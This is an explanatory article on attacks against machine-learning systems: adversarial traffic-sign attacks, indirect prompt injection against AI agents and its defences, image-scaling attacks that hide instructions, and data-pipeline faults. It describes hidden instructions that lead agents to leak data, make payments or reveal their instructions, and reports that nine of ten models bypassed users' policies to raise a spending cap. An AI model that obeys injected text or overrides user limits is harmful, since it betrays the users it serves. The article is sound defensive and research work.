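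None of the attacks' inventors had released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt all three attacks with the inventors' advice. The rebuilt versions did about as well as the originals on research models, or better. The tests were limited to drives in sunshine on the roof of a car park, at 5 miles per hour. Map data cannot explain the failures, because no map would list a temporary sign on a roof. The brands that the tested cars could have come from account for about a third of US sales of cars with sign recognition, but the results apply to that share only if each tested model is representative of its whole brand.

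The two averages also measure different things. The original papers mostly reported the share of video frames in which an attack worked. Wang and colleagues measured whether the car displayed the sign when the driver needed it. An attack can do well on the first measure and fail completely on the second.

### Signs that stay in memory

To find out why, Wang and colleagues parked each car, displayed a sign for one or three seconds, removed it and waited up to a minute before driving past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars had kept the sign in memory. Ordinary object tracking, which links detections from one frame to the next, typically keeps an object for three seconds at most, but these systems stored the sign until the car had passed its position, however long that took. The design makes sense because a stop sign applies until the car reaches it and a new speed limit applies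 only from the sign onwards.

Memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. Suppose the camera records n frames as the car approaches, a single detection is enough to store a sign, and an attack works in each frame with probability p, independently of the others. To hide a sign, the attack has to work in every frame, which has probability

p × p × … × p = pⁿ

To fake one, it has to work only once. It fails in all n frames with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so it succeeds with probability

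1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.9 and n = 10, an attempt to hide a sign succeeds about 35 per cent of the time, and an attempt to fake one almost always succeeds. Even a poor attack with p = 0.1 would fake a sign 65 per cent of the time, but it would almost never hide one.

Real frames aren't independent, because consecutive pictures of a sign look much alike. If an attack with p = 0.9 worked in either all ten frames or none, hiding and faking would both succeed 90 per cent of the time. The true rate for hiding should usually lie between 35 and 90 per cent. Some evidence suggests that results vary a good deal between frames. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) examined commercial systems with millions of users and found that a physical attack could come close to its goal in one video frame and fail badly in another. They suggested treating this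 variation as a sign that an attack is under way.

Wang and colleagues use a more realistic version of the formula. They replace single frames with periods just long enough for the car to store a sign. If the car can normally detect a sign from distance d, travels at speed v and needs time τ to store it, there are m = d/(vτ) such periods. They divide the approach into k equal stretches and measure the attack's success rate rᵢ in each:

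hiding = (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ)^(m/k)

faking = 1 − [(1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₖ)]^(m/k)

An attack that never works in the first half of the approach and always works in the second has an average success rate of 50 per cent, but the formulas give 0 per cent for hiding and 100 per cent for faking. For an attack that works half the time in each of five periods, they give 3 per cent for hiding and 97 per cent for faking.

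They then printed the three hiding attacks and filmed them outdoors, using research models that the attacker knew fully. They averaged the formula's results over speeds of 25 to 35 miles per hour and storage times of up to one second. The 2018 sticker attack worked in 56.8 per cent of frames on average, but its score fell to 6.6 per cent once they allowed for memory. At close range, between 5 and 10 metres from the sign, it worked in only 10 per cent of frames. The 2019 attack's score fell from 87.1 to 45.1 per cent, and the 2022 attack's from 47.5 to 5.2 per cent. On six other research models, the average for all three attacks fell from 39.1 to 12.6 per cent, much closer to the 6.67 per cent on real cars.

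The adjustment also reverses the ranking of two attacks proposed by Zhao and colleagues, one hiding and one faking. The hiding attack has the higher success rate when results are averaged over frames. After allowing for memory, the faking attack succeeded 87.6 per cent of the time on the known model, compared with 45.1 per cent for the hiding attack. On the other models, faking succeeded 64.2 per cent of the time and hiding 12.4 per cent.

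Memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed on real cars, because the only car without it resisted every attack and the only car that missed altered stop signs had it. Wang and colleagues could not examine the software, so they could only speculate about other causes. The low test speed may also have contributed. At 5 miles per hour a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, and at 30 miles per hour it takes less than 4, so the cameras had far more chances to detect a sign than they would in traffic.

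### New sign attacks in late 2025

If memory helps fake signs, attacks that use them should work better on commercial cars. In November 2025, Ma, Wang and colleagues tested one such attack in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. Their method, DiffSign, uses an image generator to make pictures that resemble street art or advertising, some with pandas or robots, but that a recognition system identifies as a particular sign. An attacker could put such a picture on a billboard or the back of a van without touching a real sign.

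Researchers tested posters on two commercial cars from leading brands. They placed the posters straight ahead or to one side and drove past ten times in each arrangement. One poster imitated a 5 km/h speed limit sign and another a "children crossing" sign. The cars displayed the false sign in 97 per cent of runs. Between runs, the researchers moved each car away to clear its memory, so that an earlier detection could not inflate the result.

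Fake stop signs were less reliable, and Ma and colleagues tried them only on research models. The signs worked in 85.4 per cent of frames in sunshine and 47.8 per cent at night. Ma and colleagues predict that a car with memory would still register the sign every time. When they showed some of the pictures to 121 people, 21 per cent thought they saw a real sign, compared with 90 per cent for a genuine one.

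In these tests, as in those of Wang and colleagues, the evidence from commercial cars is what appeared on the display. In a driving simulator, a DiffSign stop sign made the car stop in all ten trials. The drives in commercial cars did not measure whether the car would brake for such a sign, which depends on how its other software uses the detection.

*The Outline of Deception*, from December 2025, describes an attack that adds a thin patterned border to a sign and leaves the number or symbol uncovered, so that drivers are less likely to notice. The paper reports no test on a commercial system. On digital images, the attack's best success rates against four research classifiers were between 80 and 92 per cent. For the physical test, Ji, Hu and colleagues printed the signs on A4 paper, photographed them with a phone and cropped the pictures before classifying them. Cropping removes the step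 of finding the sign in a street scene, and still photographs can't show whether the attack would keep working throughout a car's approach.

### What attackers do outside research

Researchers carried out every attack described so far. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database and found no real incident involving adversarial examples. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, contains supposedly real cases. However, according to *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023), some were tests by academics with no malicious purpose, and it is unclear who would want to carry out such attacks in practice.

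People often evade classifiers, usually by simpler means. Apruzzese and colleagues obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system looks for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the system gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to check by hand. Most were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks that had been known for decades and still worked.

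A larger study by Ji, Lee and colleagues, *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024), supports this. They ran detectors on about 451,000 real phishing pages that impersonated 270 brands, and examined 6,000 of the failures by hand. Some pages had no logo, which defeats any detector that compares logos. Others had changed a logo's colour, or wrote "FACEBOOK" in capitals and a different font. Some left out the login form that one stage of the detector checks for. Others used logos that the detector confused with those of harmless sites. This last group is the closest to adversarial examples, but it is impossible to tell from a finished logo whether its maker used a gradient, copied another site or fooled the detector by chance.

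Attackers probably choose simple methods mainly to save time and effort. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a hidden detector in as few attempts as possible. The winning team needed 320 attempts but was the last to submit, while the third-placed team needed 608 but was the first to finish. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing instead of algorithms. A criminal may well care more about saving time than attempts.

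The design of these systems also makes gradients less useful to attackers. Facebook's spam filter has four layers, and the early ones block attacks that depend on sending many variations. Few posts reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful, and the filter does not return its verdict immediately. A spammer may never learn whether a model helped block a post. Ivan Evtimov and colleagues found that even attackers with complete knowledge of a commercial system seldom succeeded on their first attempt, and therefore recommend cutting off anyone who submits several suspicious inputs. Although Evtimov helped design the 2018 stop-sign stickers, he and his colleagues conclude that the kind of adversarial example researchers study most is not a significant concern for deployed systems.

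Some attackers may use a cruder version of the same search. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a malicious file and keeps whichever version does best against the detector. The attacker needs time and some way of seeing the detector's response, but no gradient, so a defence that works only by hiding the gradient would not stop this attack.

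The evidence that attackers avoid gradients is weaker than the title *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* suggests. Incident databases depend on somebody noticing an attack and working out how it was done, and a successful evasion may go unnoticed. Apruzzese and colleagues say of their own answer, "we cannot prove it (yet)", and call for forensic methods to identify adversarial examples after the fact. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that detects network intrusions, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients, but it cites Apruzzese for this and adds no new search. The cost argument is also weaker for road signs, because designing a poster that works on a popular car takes expertise, but anyone with a large printer can use a published design.

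## Instructions hidden in text that a model reads

Misleading a language model can be much easier than misleading a camera-based system, because an attacker can write an instruction in ordinary English and leave it on a web page or in an email that an AI assistant will read. This attack, called prompt injection, works when the model follows instructions in text that it was only meant to process.

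A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each reply, the surrounding software joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and any outside material into one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give outside material less authority. But the markers are tokens too, and the model runs the same calculations on the whole sequence. Nothing in the format stops a sentence on a web page from affecting the reply as strongly as the user's request. Conventional software can keep instructions separate from data. A payment system, for example, can store whatever a customer types in the description field without running it as a command.

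Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a page about growing tomatoes. The software fetches the page and adds its text after the request. Near the bottom, the page's owner has asked any AI system reading it to include a recipe for flan. The model has received two requests, and only its training leads it to favour one over the other. The user may get the summary alone or with a flan recipe at the end. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found pranks like this on real websites and rates them low-severity.

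Refusing to answer is a poor defence against prompt injection. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, contrast these attacks with jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker and the model can decline the harmful request. In the tomato example, the user has done nothing wrong and still wants the summary, so the model has to ignore the injected request and use the rest of the page.

Adversarial pictures and injected instructions both reach the model through input it has to accept. Unlike the changes to a picture, an injected sentence takes no expertise to write, and anyone who finds it can read it. Attackers often hide the sentence by using white text on a white background or a font size of zero, and some hide it in a picture so that it becomes legible only after software shrinks the picture. Injected instructions can also do more harm, because a language model may have access to email,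 files or money, while an image classifier can only give a wrong label. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* cites the security company Forcepoint, which considers a browser assistant low-risk if it only summarises pages, but a high-impact target if it can send emails, run commands or make payments.

### Demonstrations on commercial products

Researchers have repeatedly shown that such attacks work on real products. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026), the security firm Blue41 describes a test on Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The testers sent €0.02 to a customer account with an instruction in the payment description. When the customer asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, the assistant retrieved the description and could then show the customer a convincing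 phishing message. The attacker needed no access to the customer's phone. Blue41 helped the bank secure the assistant.

Coding agents have the same weakness, because they read files that other people wrote. The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026) describes a flaw in Amazon's coding agent. If a user opened a project containing specially written files and then sent the agent a message, the agent could leak sensitive data.

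Some attacks on agents need no injected text. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that any browser extension could forge a user's click and make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome run one of nine built-in tasks, which could include reading the user's Gmail. The flaw was in Claude for Chrome's software, which did not check that the click was real.

### Attempts outside research

Criminals have tried prompt injection, though there is little sign of them using gradient-based attacks. In December 2025 Unit 42 reported a scam page for "military glasses" with 24 hidden attempts to make an AI system approve it as an advertisement. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt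 in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the group put the prompt in its malware to disrupt AI tools that analyse code, presumably hoping that a model would refuse to process the file.

The largest collection of real attempts is in *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They started with more than a million suspicious pages that a commercial browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. After removing duplicates, they had three AI models vote on each page, which left 58,036 pages with a working instruction to redirect an agent. That is 5.3 per cent of the suspicious pages, and the share across the whole web must be far lower. Help Net Security reports that Google scanned a public web archive and found 32 per cent more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, but neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated,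 coordinated campaigns.

Criminals can also buy tools for hiding instructions. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported on these tools in August, citing research by the security company Proofpoint. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes subscriptions from about $150 a month for software that puts hidden instructions into emails, PDFs, web pages and calendar invitations. Some calendars add invitations automatically, so an agent may read the instructions before the recipient has done anything. Proofpoint calls the tools experimental and had not seen hidden instructions in emails used regularly or at scale. It suspects that criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well.

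Some fraudsters now try to deceive both people and AI agents. On 22 October 2026, Sublime Security observed emails with fake invoices for about $88,000, mostly addressed to financial controllers. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) explains that the emails also contained an instruction for AI agents, written in characters that people can't see.

In December 2026 a developer in China was using an AI agent to manage cloud services through the official command-line tool of Alibaba Cloud, an established company. He found that the tool sometimes returned a long block of English text instead of the expected data. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the text asked the agent for the computer's login name, its public internet address and the agent's own operating instructions. The developer's checks suggested that the text came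 from Alibaba's servers. The company confirmed that it had used such prompts against suspected automated abuse and promised to stop. An agent that trusted any reply from a verified provider would have had no protection against these prompts.

These cases are attempts, and there is much less evidence that they caused harm. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed success against a working ad-review system. Trent names no victim of the invoice emails. No published evidence shows that any agent gave Alibaba the requested data, and the company has not said whether it received any. Successful attacks may well have gone unreported. Anyone can find an instruction hidden on a web page, but the evidence that it worked may exist only in the logs of a private account.

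### Four kinds of defence

Developers can train a model to rank instructions, so that the developer's outrank the user's and the user's outrank any in text that a tool returns. The model only learns a tendency to follow this ranking, and a persistent enough attacker can often overcome it. A study by He and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model trained this way, on 40 tasks with an attack that rewrote the injected text up to 248 times per task. The attack succeeded in 92.5 per cent of the tasks. Further training on injected text reduced this to 10 per cent.

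A detector is meant to catch injected text before the agent acts on it. False alarms are a serious problem because normal pages are full of instructions, such as button labels and help text. Chen and colleagues asked 16 models to classify pages, and the most accurate, GPT-6 Astra, wrongly flagged about 14 to 15 per cent of harmless ones. A small detector they trained for the task wrongly flagged 1.35 per cent when it read the pages' HTML code. But if one page in 1,000 contains an injection, even that detector would raise 13 or 14 false alarms for each injection. Chen and colleagues also found that some models recognise an injection when asked to look for one, yet follow the same injection while working on a task.

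Some designs separate trusted from untrusted data outside the model. In CaMeL, one model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. Another model reads the outside material but has no tools, and the plan is already set, so an injected command cannot add an action to it. The command can still put false information into a summary. He et al. found that CaMeL reduced the success rate of fixed attacks on a small model, Qwen3-4B, from 33.3 to 1.7 per cent.

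The separation makes agents less useful, because many tasks require reading something before deciding what to do next. In a small test on GPT-4o mini, an older model, *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) found that CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 45 to 5 per cent, but also cut the share of user tasks completed under attack from 70 to 32.5 per cent. With PromptArmor, another defence, attacks succeeded 12.5 per cent of the time and the agent completed 75 per cent of tasks. *MetaPI* (2026) tested defences against attackers who could adapt and found none that kept agents both secure and useful.

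Limiting an agent's permissions helps even when an injection fools the model, because an agent that can't send email can't leak a file that way. But the limit has to be beyond the agent's control. Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested ten leading models, and nine bypassed the user's policies to raise a spending cap, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026). Permissions also do little against an attack like the one on Bunq, which needed only an assistant that could talk to a customer who trusted it.

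### Attackers who adapt

As with defences for image classifiers, a low attack success rate is weak evidence that a defence works unless the attackers could adapt. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes how the results changed. By mid-2025, fixed attacks no longer worked on leading models. That autumn, researchers used a language model to keep rewriting the attacks, and the success rate against twelve defences rose from nearly zero to over 90 per cent. Developers improved their models again, and by autumn 2026, attacks that people devised in a public contest worked on recent Gemini models less than 1 per cent of the time.

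Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind then built a stronger attacker, made up of teams of AI agents that work in parallel, share notes and study the best attempts so far. In each of 100 scenarios, the injected text had to make a model use a harmless tool unrelated to the user's request, for example to record somebody's vital signs while the user was booking a tutor. The agents reliably found text that worked, even on models that had seemed robust, and more capable attackers succeeded more often.

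The test favoured the attacker in several ways. It used a harmless action, which a model may be less likely to refuse than a request to steal data. Google had turned off Gemini's usual safeguards, and the attacking agents received partial credit for near misses, feedback that a real attacker might never see.

Rewriting also made instructions from live websites much more effective. The instructions succeeded in only a few per cent of tasks when Chen and colleagues used them unchanged. After a program analysed each failure and revised the text, the average success rate rose to 78.8 per cent. The criminals who wrote the originals may not have had such a program, or may not have needed one.

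Repeated attempts also make an attack much more likely to succeed. VentureBeat cites Anthropic's February 2026 tests of a model that operates a computer through its graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6 per cent by the 200th attempt. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rate would have passed 80 per cent within ten attempts. The slower rise suggests that some scenarios were much harder to attack than others.

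Newer models resist these attacks better. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios. The rates below come from different tasks, so readers cannot use them to rank the models, but they show how much an attack's success depends on the attacker.

| Target | What the attacker could do | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B with CaMeL | Use fixed text | 1.7% | He and colleagues |
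| Claude Opus 5, general test by the firm Gray Swan | Make 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Qwen3.6-27B after training against varied attacks | Rewrite up to 248 times | 5.0% | He and colleagues |
| Anthropic model operating a computer, with safeguards | Make 200 attempts | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Several browser agents | Rewrite after each failure | 78.8% on average | Chen and colleagues |

### When a larger set of attacks gave a weaker defence

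Developers often attack their own models, a practice called red-teaming, and then train the models on the attacks that worked. He et al. tested the expectation that more successful attacks produce a better defence. They ran two automated tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.8 per cent of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.4 per cent and collected 4,282.

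The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes. They then tried three unfamiliar attacks on both copies. The most successful attack hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 47.5 per cent of tasks, and the other copy in 27.5 per cent. They repeated the comparison with a second model and a second training method, and the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four cases.

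He and his colleagues think that the tools kept finding the same few tricks. Once a tool finds that it can redirect an agent by claiming that the user's task is already finished, it earns a reward each time it repeats the claim. Both tools were also rewarded for varying their attacks, but these rewards measured differences in wording, so RL-Hammer could earn them by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of versions of one trick may learn to resist that trick but few others.

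To check this, the team used a language model to describe how each attack redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They reduced each tool's descriptions to a short list of techniques and scored, from 0 to 1, how well each list explained a set of unfamiliar attacks. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's stopped improving early in the search. The team's own tool, PIPETTE, is given an extra reward for a successful attack that the existing list does not explain, and its score reached about 0.6.

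PIPETTE also collected the most attacks, 8,299, and gave the best defence in all four cases, so having more attacks is not harmful in itself. The improvement most likely came from the variety of attacks, though the collections also differed in size and in how the tools sampled attacks.

The evidence for the original surprising result is rather weak. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the final test had only 40 tasks, chosen because simple attacks had already succeeded on them. The largest gap between the two collections was 19 hijacked tasks against 11. In the other three cases they differed by only one or two tasks, which could easily be chance.

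### Whether the flaw can be fixed

Many researchers see prompt injection as inherent in how language models work. Training can make a model less likely to obey outside text, but it can't guarantee that the model never will as long as instructions and data arrive in one sequence. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. Results since mid-2025 fit this view, because stronger attackers have repeatedly succeeded against models that resisted earlier attackers.

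Companies that sell agents mostly accept this and try to make the remaining risk small. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes how Anthropic, Microsoft and Google combine several safeguards. In August 2025, attacks on Claude for Chrome succeeded in 23.6 per cent of Anthropic's 123 test cases before the company added safeguards (Willison, 2025). An attacker that combined many known techniques succeeded about 1 per cent of the time against a later version, a rate that PYMNTS still describes as a meaningful risk.

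Layers of defence work best when they fail independently. If a model follows 5 per cent of injections and a detector independently misses 10 per cent, only 0.5 per cent should get past both. But an attacker who can keep trying will look for text that defeats both, and the combined protection will then be weaker. In Anthropic's February tests, safeguards only reduced the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6 to 57.1 per cent.

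CaMeL is the best reason to doubt that the flaw must remain in every deployed system, because it uses ordinary software to enforce a separation that the model can't. For agents that need more freedom than CaMeL allows, whether a low attack success rate is tolerable depends on what they can do. A criminal who sends a hidden instruction to 10,000 agents and succeeds 1 per cent of the time has hijacked 100 of them. That would hardly matter if the agents only summarised web pages, but would matter a great deal if they could make payments.

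## Faults in preprocessing and data pipelines

Many image classifiers accept pictures of only one size. VGG19, a standard classifier, takes 224 by 224 pixels, so other software has to shrink larger pictures first. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, keeps pixels at regular intervals and discards the rest. When it shrinks a picture of 1,792 by 1,792 pixels to 224 by 224, it keeps one pixel in every 64. Anyone who controls those pixels, less than 2 per cent of the original picture, therefore controls the model's entire input.

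### How shrinking changes a picture

The cause is aliasing, in which a pattern sampled too rarely turns into a different pattern. A row of pixels in which every eighth one is black and the rest are white looks pale grey from a distance. A program that keeps only every eighth pixel will produce a solid black row if it starts on a black pixel, and a solid white one otherwise. According to the Nyquist–Shannon theorem, sampling captures a pattern reliably only if the sampling rate is at least twice the pattern's highest frequency. The same effect makes wheels seem to turn backwards in films.

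Most scaling methods reduce aliasing by averaging neighbouring pixels. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, worked out how much protection this gives. If a picture shrinks by a factor β in each direction, and each new pixel is an average over a window σ pixels wide, the share r of the original pixels that affect the result is at most

r ≤ (σ/β)²

The table applies this to a factor of eight, using the window widths that Quiring and colleagues found in three popular image libraries.

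| Scaling method | Window width in pixels | Largest share of pixels used |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour, all three libraries | 1 | 1.6% |
| Bilinear, OpenCV and TensorFlow | 2 | 6.3% |
| Bicubic, OpenCV and TensorFlow | 4 | 25% |
| Area, all three libraries | 8 | 100% |
| Bilinear, Pillow | 16 | 100%, with overlapping windows |

When scaling software uses only a small share of an image's pixels, an attacker can change those pixels and leave the rest alone. A picture that looks like a cat at full size can then become a picture of a dog when the software shrinks it. The model correctly labels the dog it receives, so training it to resist adversarial examples would not help. The attacker needs to know only the scaling method and the final size, not anything about the model, and the popular libraries offer few options to try.

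*Seeing is Not Believing* (2019) introduced image-scaling attacks and used them to make image services from Microsoft Azure, Aliyun, Baidu and Tencent mislabel pictures, even though the services did not disclose the details of their scaling. Quiring and colleagues then explained why the attacks work. To test how visible the changes were, they altered 600 pictures and asked 36 people what they could see in some of them. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, most of the hidden pictures went unnoticed once the scaling factor exceeded five. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, people always noticed them, because the attack had to change so many pixels.

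This research also produced good defences. Area scaling gives every pixel in the window equal weight, which leaves an attacker little control over the result. Another defence replaces each influential pixel with the median of its neighbours before scaling, so an attacker would have to change about half of those neighbours, which leaves visible traces. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) concluded that the attacks are easy to detect and defeat, and that only some platforms' default methods are vulnerable. In TU Braunschweig's announcement of the work (2020), the computer scientist Konrad Rieck said that nobody had reported a real attack. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) found that software can reliably detect attacks that change the whole reduced picture, even when the attacker knows about the detector.

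### Instructions that appear in the smaller picture

Newer models are less strict about image size, but the products built around them often still shrink large uploads. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in August 2025, combined image scaling with prompt injection. The company made pictures that looked harmless at full size but contained a legible instruction after scaling. The attack worked on Google's Gemini web interface and API, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and the command-line tool Gemini CLI, as well as on Genspark, another company's AI product.

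The most serious harm occurred in Gemini CLI. When a user uploaded a picture, the hidden instruction made the agent use Zapier, a service that connects applications, to email data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker. Gemini CLI showed no preview of the scaled-down picture and did not ask for confirmation.

Trail of Bits and Google disagree about how much the attack depended on the settings. Trail of Bits used what it describes as the default configuration for the Zapier connection, which approves every tool call automatically. According to AllMind, a financial-news service, Google replied that the risk arises only if a user manually turns off safeguards, and that the default product is not vulnerable. The setting affects the theft of data, but not whether the model receives the hidden instruction. Vertex AI Studio, for example, showed the user the full-size picture while the model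 received the smaller one.

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploaded pictures instead of shrinking them. If a product has to shrink pictures, it should show users exactly what the model receives. Text in a picture should not trigger a sensitive tool call unless the user explicitly confirms it. The company advises against relying on a safer scaling method, because attacks are not limited to the common scaling methods.

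Later work gives some support to that advice. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to blend text into busy scenes such as foliage or woven fabric. The words are hard to pick out among the fine detail but become easier to read as the detail disappears. The attack does not depend on skipped pixels, so area scaling only reduced its success rate from 68 to 67 per cent.

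Zhao and colleagues made 300 pictures of 512 by 512 pixels for their main test and counted an attack as successful only if a model could read the text in the reduced version but not in the original. The average success rate on four commercial models was 58.75 per cent at 64 by 64 pixels, 17.7 per cent at 128 by 128 and 5.6 per cent at 336 by 336. Zhao and colleagues describe the smallest size as a stress test, and the older classifiers that Quiring and colleagues mention used 224 pixels or more. Models also seldom acted on the text they read. Two web agents did something relevant to the attacker's aim in about 4 per cent of trials, compared with about 2 per cent in the baseline.

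An attacker who can observe a model's responses may do much better. *Chameleon* (2025) adjusted its pictures after each response and succeeded 84.5 per cent of the time, compared with 32.1 per cent for fixed attacks. The text appears only at some sizes, so Zhao and colleagues built a detector that compares the full-size picture with nine smaller versions. It reduced their attack's success rate from 61.4 to 24.3 per cent. After the attack adapted to the detector for one round, the rate was 15.0 per cent with the detector and 42.5 per cent without it.

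### One feature, two programs

Scaling can also change a model's input without an attacker. To shrink an image by a factor of eight, Pillow's "bilinear" scaling averages over 16 pixels and OpenCV's averages over two. If a team trains a model on pictures scaled with one library and uses the other in the finished product, the model will receive different pictures from the same files.

Training-serving skew occurs when one program prepares the training data, another prepares live inputs, and the two compute the same feature differently. Companies often have two programs because the training program can spend all night on years of stored records, while the live one has to respond in a fraction of a second. Different teams may write them, sometimes in different programming languages.

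Suppose a lender's model estimates the chance of default as 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where

s = −1 − 0.5 × (years in current job)

Some applicants leave the job question blank. The training program records a blank as 0, which gives s = −1 and a default risk of 27 per cent. The live program records it as −1, which gives s = −0.5 and a risk of 38 per cent. If the lender refuses anyone above 30 per cent, it will refuse every applicant who leaves the question blank, although the model it tested would have approved them. The test can't reveal the problem because the held-out data came from the training program, and the live program doesn't crash because −1 is a valid number.

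A simple check for negative years would catch this fault, but not if the codes were reversed. The live program would then record a blank as 0, and the model would treat these applicants like people who had just started a job. The Equifax error was similarly hard to spot, because a calculation from the wrong date still produces a plausible number.

The obvious remedy is to use the same code in training and in the live system, and another is to store the features that the live system computes and train on those. Neither is always possible. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) describe a feature that is unavailable in the live system, so engineers have to use two substitutes. In another of their examples, the software logs a feature incorrectly for four days, and anyone who trains on the log has to know about the error.

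### Why one repair causes another fault

Sculley and colleagues at Google borrowed the idea of technical debt from software engineering, where it means the extra maintenance a team must do later because it took shortcuts to release a product sooner. They argue that machine learning is especially prone to technical debt because its parts depend on each other through data, and ordinary programming tools can't trace those connections.

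They call the most general problem entanglement, or "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose a lender wants to estimate how much an applicant can afford to repay each month, and the right answer is a fifth of monthly income. It has two slightly inaccurate measures of income, x₁ from the application form and x₂ from bank records. If they are equally accurate, a linear model will give them about the same weight:

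affordable repayment = 0.1 × x₁ + 0.1 × x₂

For someone who earns €4,000 a month, the estimate is about €800. If the lender starts checking the form against payslips, x₁ becomes exact and the best weights become 0.2 and 0, because the bank records only add error. If the lender instead removes the question from the form and the software fills in 0, the best weight for x₂ is about 0.2, and the old model halves every estimate. In both cases the model's weight on the bank records is now wrong, although nobody has changed those records.

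Retraining would correct the weights, but the team has to know that something changed. Changes are hard to notice when another team or company supplies the data, which Sculley and colleagues call an unstable data dependency. Correcting a fault in the data can also introduce errors. If the bank data had always understated income by 20 per cent, a model that used only those data would have learned a weight of 0.25 instead of 0.2 to compensate. When the supplier corrected the fault, every estimate would become 25 per cent too high. A team can protect itself by keeping a fixed copy of the data source until it has tested the new version, but the copy may go out of date and somebody has to maintain it.

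Correction cascades arise when a team adjusts an existing model instead of building a new one. Suppose a model for personal loans overstates the default risk of shop owners by five percentage points. A team that lends to shops adds a second model, which learns to subtract five points from the first model's output. If the first team later fixes its model, the second model's estimates for shop owners will be five points too low. When several corrections are stacked, improving any one model can make the whole system worse. Sculley and colleagues suggest giving the original model the information it needs to tell the cases apart, or building a separate model despite the extra work.

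An undeclared consumer is a system that uses a model's output without the knowledge of the team that runs the model. A marketing department might find the lender's risk scores in a log file and start sending credit-card offers to everyone below a certain score. If the lending team then changes the scale of the scores, the offers go to different people, and neither team knows why. Such connections can also create hidden feedback loops. Restricting access to the scores would prevent such use, but engineers under deadline pressure tend to use whatever data is most convenient.

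The paper draws on its writers' experience and does not measure how often any of these problems occur. Its examples are mostly hypothetical, so it is better evidence that the mechanisms are plausible than that they are common.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Correlated features also cause problems before anything changes. If the two measures of income were identical throughout the training data, any pair of weights that add up to 0.2 would fit equally well. One model might rely entirely on the form, another on the bank records, and a third on both equally. All three would score the same on held-out data. But if the form's figure dropped to 0, their estimates for the person earning €4,000 would be €0, €800 and €400.

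In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models with equally good held-out scores. They distinguish this from cases in which relying on a misleading pattern in the data improves a model's score. For example, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they thought were cancerous, and a model trained on the photographs relied heavily on the ink. Any accurate model trained on those photographs would probably have the same fault, whereas two runs of an underspecified process on the same data can produce models with different faults.

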